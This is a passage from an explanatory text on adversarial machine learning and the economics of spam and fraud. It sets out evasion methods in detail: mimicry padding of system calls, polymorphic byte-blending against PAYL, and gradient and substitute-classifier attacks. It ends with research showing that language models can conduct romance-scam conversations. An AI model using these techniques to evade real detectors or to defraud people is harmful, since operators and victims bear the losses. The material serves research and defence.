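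## Imitating normal behaviour, and the arrival of gradient attacks

A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail, whereas an anomaly detector learns only what is normal and flags whatever departs from it. SRI's IDES did this with the habits of computer users. Such a detector can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, which a list of signatures can't. But it will miss any attack that looks normal by its measurements, and an attacker who knows what it measures can try to build one.

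### Learning which system calls are normal

Programs open files, send data and start other programs by making requests to the operating system, known as system calls. Each program tends to make these calls in characteristic orders. In the 1990s Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues used this regularity to detect break-ins. Their detector, modelled on the immune system, learned to recognise a program's own behaviour and treated anything else as foreign.

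During training, the detector records the calls a program makes while nobody is attacking it, and stores every run of six consecutive calls. Later it slides a window of six along the program's calls and counts the runs missing from its database. Tan and Maxion (2002) noted that window length had a large effect on performance, and that how to choose it remained a puzzle throughout the research on this detector.

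A version called pH, by Anil Somayaji and Forrest, also slows a suspicious program down. It delays each call by 2ᵐ units of time, where m is the number of mismatches in the last 128 calls. Ten mismatches delay each call by 1,024 units, which would cripple most attacks.

Ordinary break-ins stand out in such a system. A mail program would rarely open a file, wait for a network connection and start a copy of itself in quick succession. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) asked how well the detector would do against an attacker who had studied it. They assumed that the attacker knew the algorithm and could approximate the database, because running the same software on another machine would produce a nearly identical database.

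They also assumed that he could take over the program without making any system calls, which is often possible. In a buffer overrun, for example, he sends more data than the program has reserved memory for, and the excess changes which instructions the program runs next. In later tests on four UNIX programs, this opening phase could itself look abnormal, particularly if it was long.

### Padding an attack with harmless calls

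To see how mimicry works, suppose a detector checks each pair of neighbouring calls against a database of pairs learned from a program that makes the calls *open, read, close, open, write, close*. The attacker wants to make the calls *read, write*, but that pair is not in the database. He therefore makes the calls *read, close, open, write*, in which every neighbouring pair is in the database.

He doesn't want to close or open anything, so he gives those two calls invalid arguments, such as the name of a file that doesn't exist. The operating system refuses both requests, but the detector records only the names of the calls, so it misses the refusals. Wagner and Soto found that an attacker could neutralise almost any system call this way. One of the few exceptions was *exit*, which ends the program whatever its argument.

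With a window of six, finding the right padding by hand would be tedious, so they turned it into a search problem. Let A be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm. Let M be the set of sequences that carry out the attack, with any number of neutralised calls in between. A mimicry attack exists exactly when

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

Both sets can be described by finite automata, simple machines that read one call at a time and have a limited number of states. The automaton for A needs to store only the last five calls, since these determine which sixth call is allowed. A standard procedure combines two automata and either finds a sequence that both accept or proves that there is none. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, this procedure took less than a second.

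They tried it on a public attack script for wuftpd, a program that serves files for download. They trained pH for two days on hundreds of large downloads and confirmed that it caught the original script. The script made 15 system calls to gain full privileges, escape the part of the disk the server was confined to, and open a command prompt.

The search found no undetectable version, because the script used three kinds of call that could not be reached through the normal database. Wagner and Soto then changed the attack to use an existing directory instead of creating one, and to add an administrator's account to the password file instead of opening a command prompt. This version needed eight calls. After a few hours of experimenting, they used the search to find a sequence of 135 calls that contained all eight and produced no mismatches.

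Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against the learned database with a second, slightly stricter program, but never ran it as a live attack. They tested only one script, one server and one detector. The detector also limited the attacker somewhat by forcing him to give up his command prompt. A smaller database of normal behaviour would have limited him further, and they advised designers to keep it as small and precise as possible. They also recommended checking each call's arguments and whether it succeeded, which would expose much of the padding.

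Tan, Killourhy and Maxion independently reached similar conclusions in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits* (2002). According to Wagner and Soto, they used different methods and gave compelling experimental evidence that attackers could blind such detectors. Other designers then built detectors that recorded which of the program's functions had led to each call, and in 2005 Christopher Kruegel and others developed a more sophisticated mimicry attack in response.

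### Matching the bytes of normal traffic

Mimicry also works against detectors that watch a network. PAYL, by Ke Wang and Salvatore Stolfo, learned how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in normal packets of a given length. It then scored a new packet by adding up the differences:

score = Σ |f̂ᵢ − fᵢ| / (σᵢ + α)

Here f̂ᵢ is the share of the packet's bytes that have value i, fᵢ is the average share in normal traffic, and σᵢ measures how much that share usually varies. The small constant α prevents division by zero.

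PAYL did well against polymorphic attacks. Their copies don't resemble one another, but they don't resemble web requests either, because web requests consist mostly of printable characters. In 2006 Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, showed how to make them resemble web requests. Their attacker already controls a computer that communicates with the target, and works as follows:

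1. He captures some normal packets and calculates a profile from them in the same way as PAYL.
2. He replaces each byte value in his code with one that occurs in normal traffic, matching the most frequent with the most frequent.
3. He adds padding until the proportions match the profile.
4. He includes a short routine that removes the padding and reverses the substitution on the target's computer. The routine and its lookup table also affect the byte counts, so he allows for them when choosing substitutes.

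The amount of padding depends on the byte value that the disguised code overuses most. If δ is the largest value of f̂ᵢ / fᵢ before padding, the attacker can match the profile exactly by making the packet δ times as long. In this invented example, normal traffic has only three byte values and the disguised code is 100 bytes long.

| Byte value | Share of normal traffic | Count in disguised code | Padding | Final count |
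|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| b | 30% | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| c | 20% | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100** | **20** | **120** |

The code overuses "a" by a factor of 60/50, or 1.2, so 20 bytes of padding are enough. If the attacker had used "c" for his most common byte value, the factor would have been 60/20, or 3, and the packet would have grown to 300 bytes.

Fogla and colleagues trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their department and gave the attacker traffic from the fifteenth. The attacker's profile of this traffic settled after only 8 to 14 packets, depending on packet length. He could split the 558-byte attack code among several packets to leave more room for padding in each.

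For comparison, they used CLET, an existing tool that pads an attack but doesn't substitute bytes. With packets of 1,460 bytes, a threshold of 355 caught every version CLET produced. The blended attack still evaded detection when they lowered the threshold to 74.5, if the attacker spread it over three packets. The table shows how many packets the attacker needed at different thresholds when using a separate substitution for each packet.

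| Normal packets wrongly flagged | 418-byte packets | 730-byte packets | 1,460-byte packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| 1% | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 2 | 1 |

A lower threshold makes the attacker send more packets, but it also causes many more false alarms. The training data averaged about 311,000 packets a day, so flagging 10% of normal traffic would produce about 31,000 false alarms daily.

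A second version of PAYL, which counted pairs of neighbouring bytes, was only marginally better at catching blended attacks. Fogla and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one-for-one substitution for pairs is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, but the attacker, like Lowd and Meek's spammer, needed only a good approximation. Counting pairs also raised the scores of normal packets, so the defender had to set a higher threshold.

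The attacker in these experiments knew the normal traffic unusually well, since his sample came from the same department as the detector's training data. Fogla and colleagues tested the attack on the first release of PAYL and argued, without testing it, that the attack would work on an improved one. Fogla and Lee later analysed blending more formally in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*. Other researchers reported that attackers were using the technique against real systems.

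As a defence, Fogla and colleagues suggested counting pairs of bytes a fixed distance apart and choosing the distance at random before training. The distance would then act as a replaceable key, like the secret pattern in a watermark detector. An attacker who knew everything else would still have to guess the distance, or several distances if the defender combined several models. Their results were only preliminary, and each extra model adds to the work of checking every packet.

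In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning would be poorly suited to intrusion detection even if attackers made no effort to hide. The experiments with pH and PAYL show some of the difficulties. Someone has to make sure that the detector's training data contains no attacks. Fogla and colleagues used several other detectors to look for known attacks in their traffic, but this couldn't rule out unknown ones. New byte values and pairs also kept appearing throughout the two weeks of training, so the detector had never seen everything that was normal.

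### Following the gradient

Wagner and Soto's search works on a list of permitted sequences, and blending works on byte counts. Against a linear classifier, the attacker can change the features with the largest weights. A nonlinear classifier has no fixed weight for each feature, because the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others, so around 2010 some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist evasion.

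In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov found apparent support for this hope. They had built a detector for malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive attack they could think of got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear support vector machine. They admitted they had no rigorous explanation, but guessed that the classifier's complex transformation of the data hid the features an attacker would need to change.

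Biggio and Roli were unconvinced. They thought that Šrndić and Laskov had in effect designed the attack for linear classifiers, so its failure told them little about a better one. To find out which features matter to a nonlinear classifier, an attacker can calculate the gradient of its score, a list of numbers showing how fast the score changes as each feature changes. With several colleagues, they turned this into a general attack in 2013. If g is the classifier's score for "malicious" and x is the original file, the attacker looks for a new version x′ that solves

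minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub

The function d measures how much the attacker has changed the sample, and d_max is the most he is willing to change it. The last condition sets a lower and an upper bound for each feature. The attacker calculates the gradient at x, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and moves to the nearest permitted point if he has gone outside the limits. He then repeats the process from the new point.

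The bounds represent the changes an attacker can make in practice. Deleting part of a malicious file may break it, while adding material that the computer will never run is much safer. When the features count things in a file, the attacker can therefore set each lower bound to the original count, so that the counts can only rise.

Suppose a simplified PDF detector uses the score 12 − pages × fonts and flags a file if the score is above zero. The attacker's file has one page and three fonts, and he is willing to make four additions.

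| Step | Pages | Fonts | Score | Effect of another page | Effect of another font |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 9 | −3 | −1 |
| Add a page | 2 | 3 | 6 | −3 | −2 |
| Add a page | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Add a page | 4 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| Add a font | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The last two columns are the gradient. With a linear classifier they would be the same in every row, so the attacker would calculate them only once. In this example, adding a page is three times as effective as adding a font at the start, but a font is the better choice by the fourth addition. If the attacker had added only fonts, the score would still be 5.

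The attack evaded nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks. Biggio and his colleagues also used it to alter images of handwritten digits. Šrndić and Laskov later applied it to PDF detectors and found that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable, contrary to their earlier guess.

### Training a substitute

The attacker needs the formula for g to calculate its gradient, and the detector's owner is unlikely to give it to him. He can instead collect data like the target's training data, label it with the target's own answers if he can query it, and train a substitute classifier. He then runs the gradient attack on the substitute and sends the result to the target. In the 2013 experiments, these attacks were very likely to work on the real classifier, but the only substitutes tested used the same learning algorithm as the target, with different training data.

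A substitute never matches the real detector exactly, so the attacker should aim for a score well beyond the threshold. Suppose the table's formula came from a substitute and the real detector uses 14 − pages × fonts. The file with four pages and three fonts scores 0 on the substitute but 2 on the real detector, which flags it. The file with four pages and four fonts scores −2 on the real detector and passes.

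Substitutes also help against classifiers that have no useful gradient. A decision tree's output stays constant over a range of inputs and then jumps, so a small change to the input usually reveals nothing. The attacker can train a smoother classifier on the same task and follow its gradient.

Some later papers claimed to attack a classifier with no knowledge of it except its outputs. Biggio and Roli thought this was exaggerated, because such an attacker still knows what the classifier is for and roughly what it measures. Adding unused code to a program, for example, won't affect a detector that monitors what the program does when it runs, so the attacker has to know which kind of detector he faces before he can learn anything from querying it.

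Biggio and Roli recommended that defenders who run such attacks on their own systems give the simulated attacker full knowledge and raise d_max step by step, recording how the classifier's accuracy falls. The resulting curve may reverse the choice between two classifiers, because the one that is slightly more accurate on ordinary inputs may fail at a much smaller d_max.

Before 2010, researchers had proposed defending linear classifiers by spreading the weight more evenly over the features, so that a spammer would have to change more words. Lowd and Meek had seen some benefit from keeping weights small. Biggio and others later derived a better-founded version from a mathematical link between the penalty on a classifier's complexity and its resistance to altered inputs.

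### What the work on deep networks added

Christian Szegedy and his co-workers reached similar attacks from a different starting point. They weren't studying spammers or virus writers. They wanted to understand what deep networks had learned about pictures, and looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and his co-workers expected large changes to the background or the shape of the object, but the changes were almost invisible. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Computer vision researchers, who had mostly not thought about attackers, then took up the subject.

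StirMark had defeated watermark detectors with changes that people could hardly see. That was less surprising than Szegedy's finding, because a watermark is faint and a faint disturbance can hide it. The objects in Szegedy's pictures were clearly visible, and the networks were among the best programs available for recognising them, so the finding raised doubts about what the networks had learned as well as about their security.

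The two formulas also serve different purposes. Szegedy's measures how sensitive a network is, so it looks for the smallest change. An attacker usually has no reason to keep the change that small. A spammer doesn't care whether his advertisement contains 20 added words or 25, as long as people can still read it and the filter passes it. Biggio and Roli thought the main misconception in later research was that adversarial examples must involve the smallest possible change.

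They illustrated the difference with an experiment on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. The system passed each picture through a deep network and used the network's output to recognise 28 objects. The attack made small changes to a picture of a bottle of laundry detergent, and the system mistook the bottle for a cup. The researchers then added a defence that rejected pictures whose network output was too far from that of any training example. It worked against small changes but caused some extra mistakes on unaltered pictures. Larger changes defeated it because they made the network's output for the detergent indistinguishable from its output for a cup, even though the picture still looked nothing like a cup. Testing only the smallest changes would have made the defence look much better than it was.

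A later review of ten years of papers at leading security conferences found more ordinary problems in the design and testing of learned detectors. One of the first it listed was data that may not reflect what the system will process in use. With such data, a detector can do well in an experiment but badly on a real network, even without a gradient attack.

### When the field began

Research on attacks against machine learning began before Szegedy's discovery appeared at a conference in 2014, though many papers on deep networks treat that discovery as the beginning. Biggio and Roli put the start in 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and others studied how spammers could evade a linear filter, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek. They also cite a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments and an annual workshop on artificial intelligence and security that held its tenth meeting in 2017.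 Both researchers have a stake in the earlier date, since a 2014 start leaves out their own gradient attack, but the papers and workshops they cite are enough to rule out 2014.

The case for 2004 is weaker. Biggio and Roli mention that Matsumoto had fooled fingerprint readers with artificial fingers by 2002. Wagner and Soto's attack, which appeared the same year, deliberately and systematically evaded a detector that had learned from examples, and it stated what the attacker knew. One could object that pH only memorised short sequences and did not generalise from them as a spam filter does. That objection applies less easily to Graham-Cumming's talk in January 2004, in which he trained one filter to defeat another. Watermarking researchers had worked out query attacks on linear detectors by 1998, though those detectors used a secret pattern instead of learned weights. If corrupting training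 data counts, Valiant had already described in 1985 an adversary who did this.

Earlier attackers had mostly set out to break a particular kind of product. The work of 2004 and 2005 was original in treating evasion as a general problem about classifiers, with researchers able to analyse how much effort evasion took and what its limits were.

The dispute also matters in practice, because researchers who don't know the earlier work may repeat its mistakes. Biggio and Roli give the example of defensive distillation, a method of training deep networks that was meant to make gradient attacks harder. A later attack got past it using a smoother substitute, essentially the idea behind the substitute classifiers of 2013. By late 2017, more than 150 papers on adversarial examples had appeared in two years, and many proposed new defences.

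## What attacks cost and who pays

Spammers use an attack only if it earns more than it costs, and companies pay for a defence only if they would lose money without it. In 2001 Anderson argued that many security failures happen because the people who could prevent them don't bear the losses.

### Those who guard and those who lose

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* begins with disputes over cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. The comparison supports Anderson's explanation that the burden of proof made the difference, but doesn't prove it, because it covers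 only four countries and they also differed in other ways.

The economist Hal Varian applied similar reasoning to hijacked computers. He thought a user might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect himself, but not even $1 to stop his computer being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Varian wanted network operators to pay for attacks launched from their networks, since they could put pressure on their customers. *Information Security Economics* retells his example with $20, as the amounts are only illustrative. It also describes a proposal by Camp and Wolfram, who compared the owner of an insecure computer to someone burning coal and suggested tradable credits like those for carbon.

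Spam filters divide costs and responsibilities in much the same way:

| Failure | Who could prevent it | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|
| A hijacked computer sends spam | Its owner or internet provider | The strangers who receive it |
| A filter misses spam | The mail provider | The user, in time or in money lost to fraud |
| A filter hides a legitimate message | The mail provider | The sender and the recipient |
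| A filter goes out of date | The mail provider | The provider, for retraining, and users, who label messages |

Users see the spam that a filter misses but may never find out about a legitimate message it blocked. A provider that judges its filter by complaints will therefore tend to block too much. It still has some reason to be careful, because users who discover a missing message may move to a competitor.

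Buyers also find it hard to judge security products. Anderson compared them to people shopping for used cars in a town with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer no more than the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the market price falls towards $1,000. Similarly, someone buying a fingerprint reader can look up its false accept rate but can't easily find out whether it accepts gelatine fingers. A manufacturer that pays for a good liveness check may therefore be unable to charge more for it.

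Anderson also argued that finding one weakness takes far less work than finding them all. Suppose a program has a million bugs, and a tester takes a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds about one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so he has probably missed the attacker's. Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, an arithmetic error that understates his case. He noted that defenders do better when one repair removes many bugs. Spam filter developers made such a repair when they changed their tokenizers to parse HTML as mail programs do.

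### A game between the filter and the spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, brought costs into the mathematics of learning. They treated spam filtering as a game in which each player tries to maximise his own average payoff:

filter's payoff = average of [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − cost of measuring features]

spammer's payoff = average of [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

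Here x is the original message and y its true class. A(x) is the message after any disguise, and C is the filter's decision. U_C and U_A give the value of each outcome to the filter and the spammer, and W is the cost of the disguise. Dalvi and his co-workers used these values in their experiments:

| Message and decision | Value to the filter | Value to the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, blocked | 1 | 0 |
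| Spam, passed | −1 | 20 |
| Ham, passed | 1 | 0 |
| Ham, blocked | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

The spammer moves first against an ordinary naive Bayes filter. He looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets his message through, and makes them only if they cost less than success is worth. Suppose he has to lower a message's score by at least 5. One change would lower it by 6 at a cost of 5, a second by 3 at a cost of 2, and a third by 2 at a cost of 2. The second and third together lower it by 5 at a cost of 4, so they are the best choice. If success is worth 20, he makes both changes, but if it is worth only 3, he leaves the message unchanged. Finding the lowest-cost set is NP-hard in general, but rounding the weights makes a good approximation quick to compute.

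The filter then works out what the spammer would do. When it receives a message x′, it estimates how often spam now looks like x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every original x that the spammer would turn into x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 messages of each kind, 4 ham and 1 spam looked like x′ before any disguise. An ordinary filter passes x′. If x′ is also the easiest disguise for another 39 spam messages, a filter that accounts for disguises should count 40 spam for every 4 ham. Blocking all 44 is worth 40 × 1 − 4 × 10 = 0, while passing them is worth −40 + 4 = −36, so this filter blocks them. If the penalty for losing a legitimate message is 100 instead of 10, blocking is worth −360 and the filter passes them.

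Checking every possible original would take far too long. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the cheapest disguise for a message, it is also the cheapest for any partly disguised version of that message. They could therefore search for originals by starting from x′ and undoing single changes. This search misses some originals, so the total is too low, but the method worked well in practice.

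They tested the method on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and the 481 spams the list had received. These are the results when losing a legitimate message costs 10:

| What the spammer may do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expects him |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
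| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter also wrongly blocked two legitimate messages. The new filter blocked none when the spammer added words and one when the spammer used synonyms. It made fewer of these errors because it was designed on the assumption that spammers usually disguise obviously suspicious messages, so a message that still looked obviously suspicious was more likely to be legitimate.

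These results depend on strong assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs and values exactly, the spammer knows the filter's weights, and nobody has poisoned the training data. The spammer also doesn't suspect that the filter was designed to anticipate his disguises. The filter can therefore calculate exactly how he will disguise a message, which a real filter could not do. Dalvi and his co-workers acknowledged that players would not normally know each other's costs, though they thought rough guesses were plausible. A year later, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter's weights, and instead let him learn about the filter by querying it.

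The main experiments also stop after one move by each side. In a longer game on the linguistics messages, the players never settled on fixed strategies, and the filter's payoff alternated between two values. In one round the spammer added the best good words, so the filter learned to associate them with spam. In the next he avoided them, so they became good words again and he went back to using them. The spammer still treated the filter as naive Bayes in the later rounds, so the experiment doesn't show how two fully informed players would behave.

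*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), by Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer, later changed the order of play. The filter's designer, called the leader, commits to a classifier, and the spammer, called the follower, sees it and responds. The leader chooses the classifier that will do best after that response. Suppose, hypothetically, that one filter misses 5% of ordinary spam but 60% of disguised spam, while another misses 12% of ordinary spam and 20% of disguised spam. A designer who looks only at existing mail picks the first filter, but one who expects disguises picks the second. This order suits a provider that must release its filter before spammers test it. The leader still has to estimate what disguises cost the spammer and what success is worth to him.

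### What a spam message earns

Dalvi and his co-workers assumed that a delivered spam was worth 20 added words. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured its value in sales in *Spamalytics* (2008). They studied Storm, a network of hijacked computers whose central servers passed instructions through proxies to the computers that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of these proxies and replaced the links in the instructions with links to harmless copies of the advertised sites. They created no extra spam, because Storm's computers would otherwise have received the same work through other proxies.

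One site copied an online pharmacy. When a visitor clicked "Checkout", the site showed an error message, so the researchers never collected names or card numbers. They counted each click as a sale, although some buyers might have changed their minds or had their cards refused.

| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
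| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

The campaign needed about 12.4 million messages for each sale. The 28 shopping baskets were worth $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. Spammers for hire reportedly charged just under $80 per million, so the campaign would have cost more than $25,000 to send at that price.

Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's owners were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves, using computers they had hijacked. The proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's computers, so the whole network might have sold $7,000 in drugs a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. Sending at the active rate all year would bring in about $3.5 million, and the pharmacy's operators would probably keep half. The researchers warned against applying their results to other campaigns. The estimate is uncertain even for this campaign, because 28 sales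 are consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 19 to 40 sales over the same length of time.

Storm also used spam to recruit more computers. Two other campaigns offered software for viewing an electronic postcard, but the software was really Storm's own program. The researchers substituted a harmless program, and 541 recipients ran it, roughly one for every 230,000 messages. Per message, far more recipients ran the program than bought drugs. The owners of the hijacked computers paid for the electricity and the network connection.

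The sales averaged about $33 per million across the 82.7 million accepted messages, or about three thousandths of a cent per message. At that rate, a spammer who pays a writer $10 to reword an advertisement must get about 300,000 more copies accepted to recover the money. Software that adds good words automatically costs almost nothing per message, which helps explain why spammers used it despite its clumsy results.

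Filters reduced these earnings considerably. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail delivered about one in 15,000 pharmacy messages to the inbox, and Hotmail delivered none. One commercial filter let through one in 760. But Storm's owners could make up for blocked messages by sending more from hijacked computers, and mail providers then had to receive and filter the extra traffic.

### The banks behind the advertisements

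In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a part of the spam business that would be harder to replace than a message. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and visited the sites. They focused on drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders to see who supplied the goods and took the payments.

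One order began with a Viagra advertisement sent by Grum, a network of hijacked computers. The link led to a site with a Russian domain name, a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. The package arrived ten days later from Chennai, India. The spammer did not have to handle most of this, because stores typically arranged payment and delivery themselves and paid their advertisers a commission of 30% to 50%.

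Levchenko and colleagues judged each stage by what it would cost sellers to replace a lost supplier and how much they would lose in the meantime. They also weighted suppliers by the number of spam-advertised domains that depended on them.

| Service | Largest supplier's share | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Almost 40% | About 900 accredited registrars |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers |
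| Card payments | Over 60% | A handful of banks willing to take the business |

Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that three banks handled the payments for 95% of the goods advertised in spam. The figure covers only three kinds of product and is based on the assumption that every site selling the same brand used the same bank, which test purchases supported with few exceptions. Little can be inferred from this figure about spam that spreads viruses or steals passwords, since those schemes don't need to accept cards.

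A seller can change an advertisement's wording in seconds and move a website cheaply, but to accept cards he needs an account with a bank that belongs to a network such as Visa. The network can fine that bank. Visa fined banks for disguising risky businesses, which may be why 85% of the pharmacy orders carried the correct code for a drug store. A customer's bank could therefore see, without analysing any email, that the customer was paying a foreign pharmacy.

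Discover's *How to stop spammers* described a proposal for Visa and Mastercard to refuse payments to known spammers' accounts. The researchers pointed out that similar restrictions already applied to some online gambling payments. The proposal raises civil liberties concerns because a private company would decide which sellers could do business. It also runs into Anderson's problem, since the banks could stop the payments but other people received the spam. Existing pressure from the card networks had not been enough to make the banks act.

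In 2012 some of the same researchers studied what happened when companies applied pressure. *Priceless*, by Damon McCoy and his co-workers, reported that owners of drug and software brands had made test purchases and complained about the banks that processed the payments. Sellers lost accounts and had trouble replacing them. This is better evidence than the concentration figures alone, because the sellers had a chance to adapt.

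Sellers of fake Twitter accounts adapted faster to a classifier. Kurt Thomas and other researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake accounts from 27 merchants and trained classifiers to recognise how each merchant registered them. They worked with Twitter to detect millions of such accounts. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later only 50% were, and the merchants had not changed their prices.

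### Charging for email in computing time

Another proposal aimed to make sending email expensive. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) noted that people often blamed spam on email being free, which lets spammers profit from even one response in a million. They calculated that charging one cent per message would cost the world $91 billion a year, which implies about 25 billion messages a day.

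In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested that senders use computing time for each message instead of paying money. In a typical version, the sender must find a number that, when combined with the recipient's address and the date and run through a scrambling function, gives a binary result starting with 20 zeros. This takes about a million attempts, but the recipient can check the answer with one. Laurie and Clayton explained that honest senders have computing time to spare, whereas a spammer would soon run out.

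The designer has to choose a puzzle hard enough to stop spammers but easy enough for everybody else. Storm's earnings of $7.86 per million messages suggest roughly how hard it must be. If a spammer with those earnings rents computers at $1 a day each, he can afford about 0.7 seconds of computing per message. A puzzle that takes one second would make him lose money, but honest senders would hardly notice it.

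But Storm's owners did not rent their computers. Suppose spammers control a million hijacked machines and want to send 120 billion messages a day, a common estimate for 2008. To cut that by 99%, the puzzle must take 72 seconds, which limits each machine to 1,200 messages a day. A volunteer who runs a mailing list with 10,000 subscribers would then need more than eight days to send one announcement from one computer. Someone whose computer is ten times slower would wait 12 minutes to send a single message.

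Laurie and Clayton worked before anyone had measured sales from spam. Their economic and security analyses gave similar levels of proof-of-work difficulty, which they checked against records from a large internet provider. According to *"Proof-of-Work" proves not to work; version 0.2*, a significant number of legitimate senders would have been unable to keep sending as much mail as before. The averages hid these senders because most users send little mail and a few send a great deal.

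Adam Back, who invented the well-known puzzle system Hashcash, objected that Laurie's analysis had ignored a milder scheme in which a sender solves a puzzle only for the first message to a stranger. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that the aim had been to test proof of work on its own, and that it "cannot be a complete solution in itself". The milder scheme would certainly help mailing lists, but a hijacked computer could still spam everyone its owner already writes to without solving any puzzles.

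Another proposal adjusted puzzle difficulty to the sender's reputation, so that a known spammer would have to do much more work than a trusted sender. This protects honest bulk senders, but the system needs a reliable way to assign reputations, and criminals gain a reason to take over trusted accounts. Dwork and others tried to make puzzles fairer by requiring many memory accesses, which reduces specialised hardware's advantage over ordinary computers but doesn't help when spammers use hijacked ordinary computers.

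Supporters remained hopeful for a while. In *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton recalled debating Dwork at a conference in 2004, when she was positive about the idea and Bill Gates was claiming that the spam problem would be dealt with within months. The blog post *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?* called the idea debatable and mentioned never having seen a full refutation of Laurie and Clayton's paper.

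### The scammer as a classifier

Some fraudulent messages cost almost nothing to send, but the fraud itself takes a lot of work. In an advance-fee scam, the sender promises a share of a fortune, then asks for one payment after another to release it, and may have to write to a victim for weeks. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why such messages tell a story that so many people recognise as a fraud.

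Herley treated the scammer as someone who has to classify. Out of N people who receive the message, a small fraction d would eventually pay. The scammer gains G from each of these people he pursues, and loses C in wasted work on everyone else he pursues. If t is the fraction of likely payers he pursues and f the fraction of other people, then

profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

A false positive here is a person who answers the first message but never pays. Because almost nobody would ever pay, even a small false positive rate f can ruin the scammer. He can't tell in advance who will pay, but a ridiculous story helps him narrow the field. It puts off nearly everyone who would later become suspicious, and those who still answer are unusually likely to pay.

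Suppose a scammer writes to a million people, 100 of whom would pay him $2,000 each. Each conversation with someone who won't pay costs him $20 in labour. A plausible story attracts 60 of the payers and 1% of everyone else, while an absurd one attracts 20 of the payers and 0.01% of everyone else.

| Story | Income | Wasted conversations | Profit at $20 each | Profit at 50 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
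| Plausible | $120,000 | 9,999 | −$79,980 | $115,000 |
| Absurd | $40,000 | 100 | $38,000 | $39,950 |

The absurd story is profitable when each conversation costs the scammer a lot. The same calculation suggests a defence, because 1,900 people or programs that reply only to waste the scammer's time would wipe out his $38,000. But Herley modelled scammers' earnings and did not measure them. Some scammers may send absurd stories because they copy old ones, and those who lose money may give up without anybody noticing.

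The last column shows what could happen if a language model held the conversations. If each conversation uses 500,000 tokens (the word fragments the model reads and writes) and a million tokens cost $1, a conversation costs 50 cents. The plausible story is then nearly three times as profitable as the absurd one. In this example, it is the better choice whenever a wasted conversation costs less than about $8. Time-wasting replies also lose most of their effect, since 1,900 of them would cost him only $950.

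Experiments suggest that language models can carry out scam conversations. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and his co-workers interviewed 145 insiders about romance scams that end in fake cryptocurrency investments. They concluded that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that a language model could take over. In a week-long test, 46% of participants complied with requests from a language model, compared with 18% for human operators. Participants did not lose any savings, so the test measured trust and small favours, not how many people would hand over large sums. Criminal gangs also force trafficked people to do much of this work, so their labour costs are lower than an ordinary business's and they would save less by automating.

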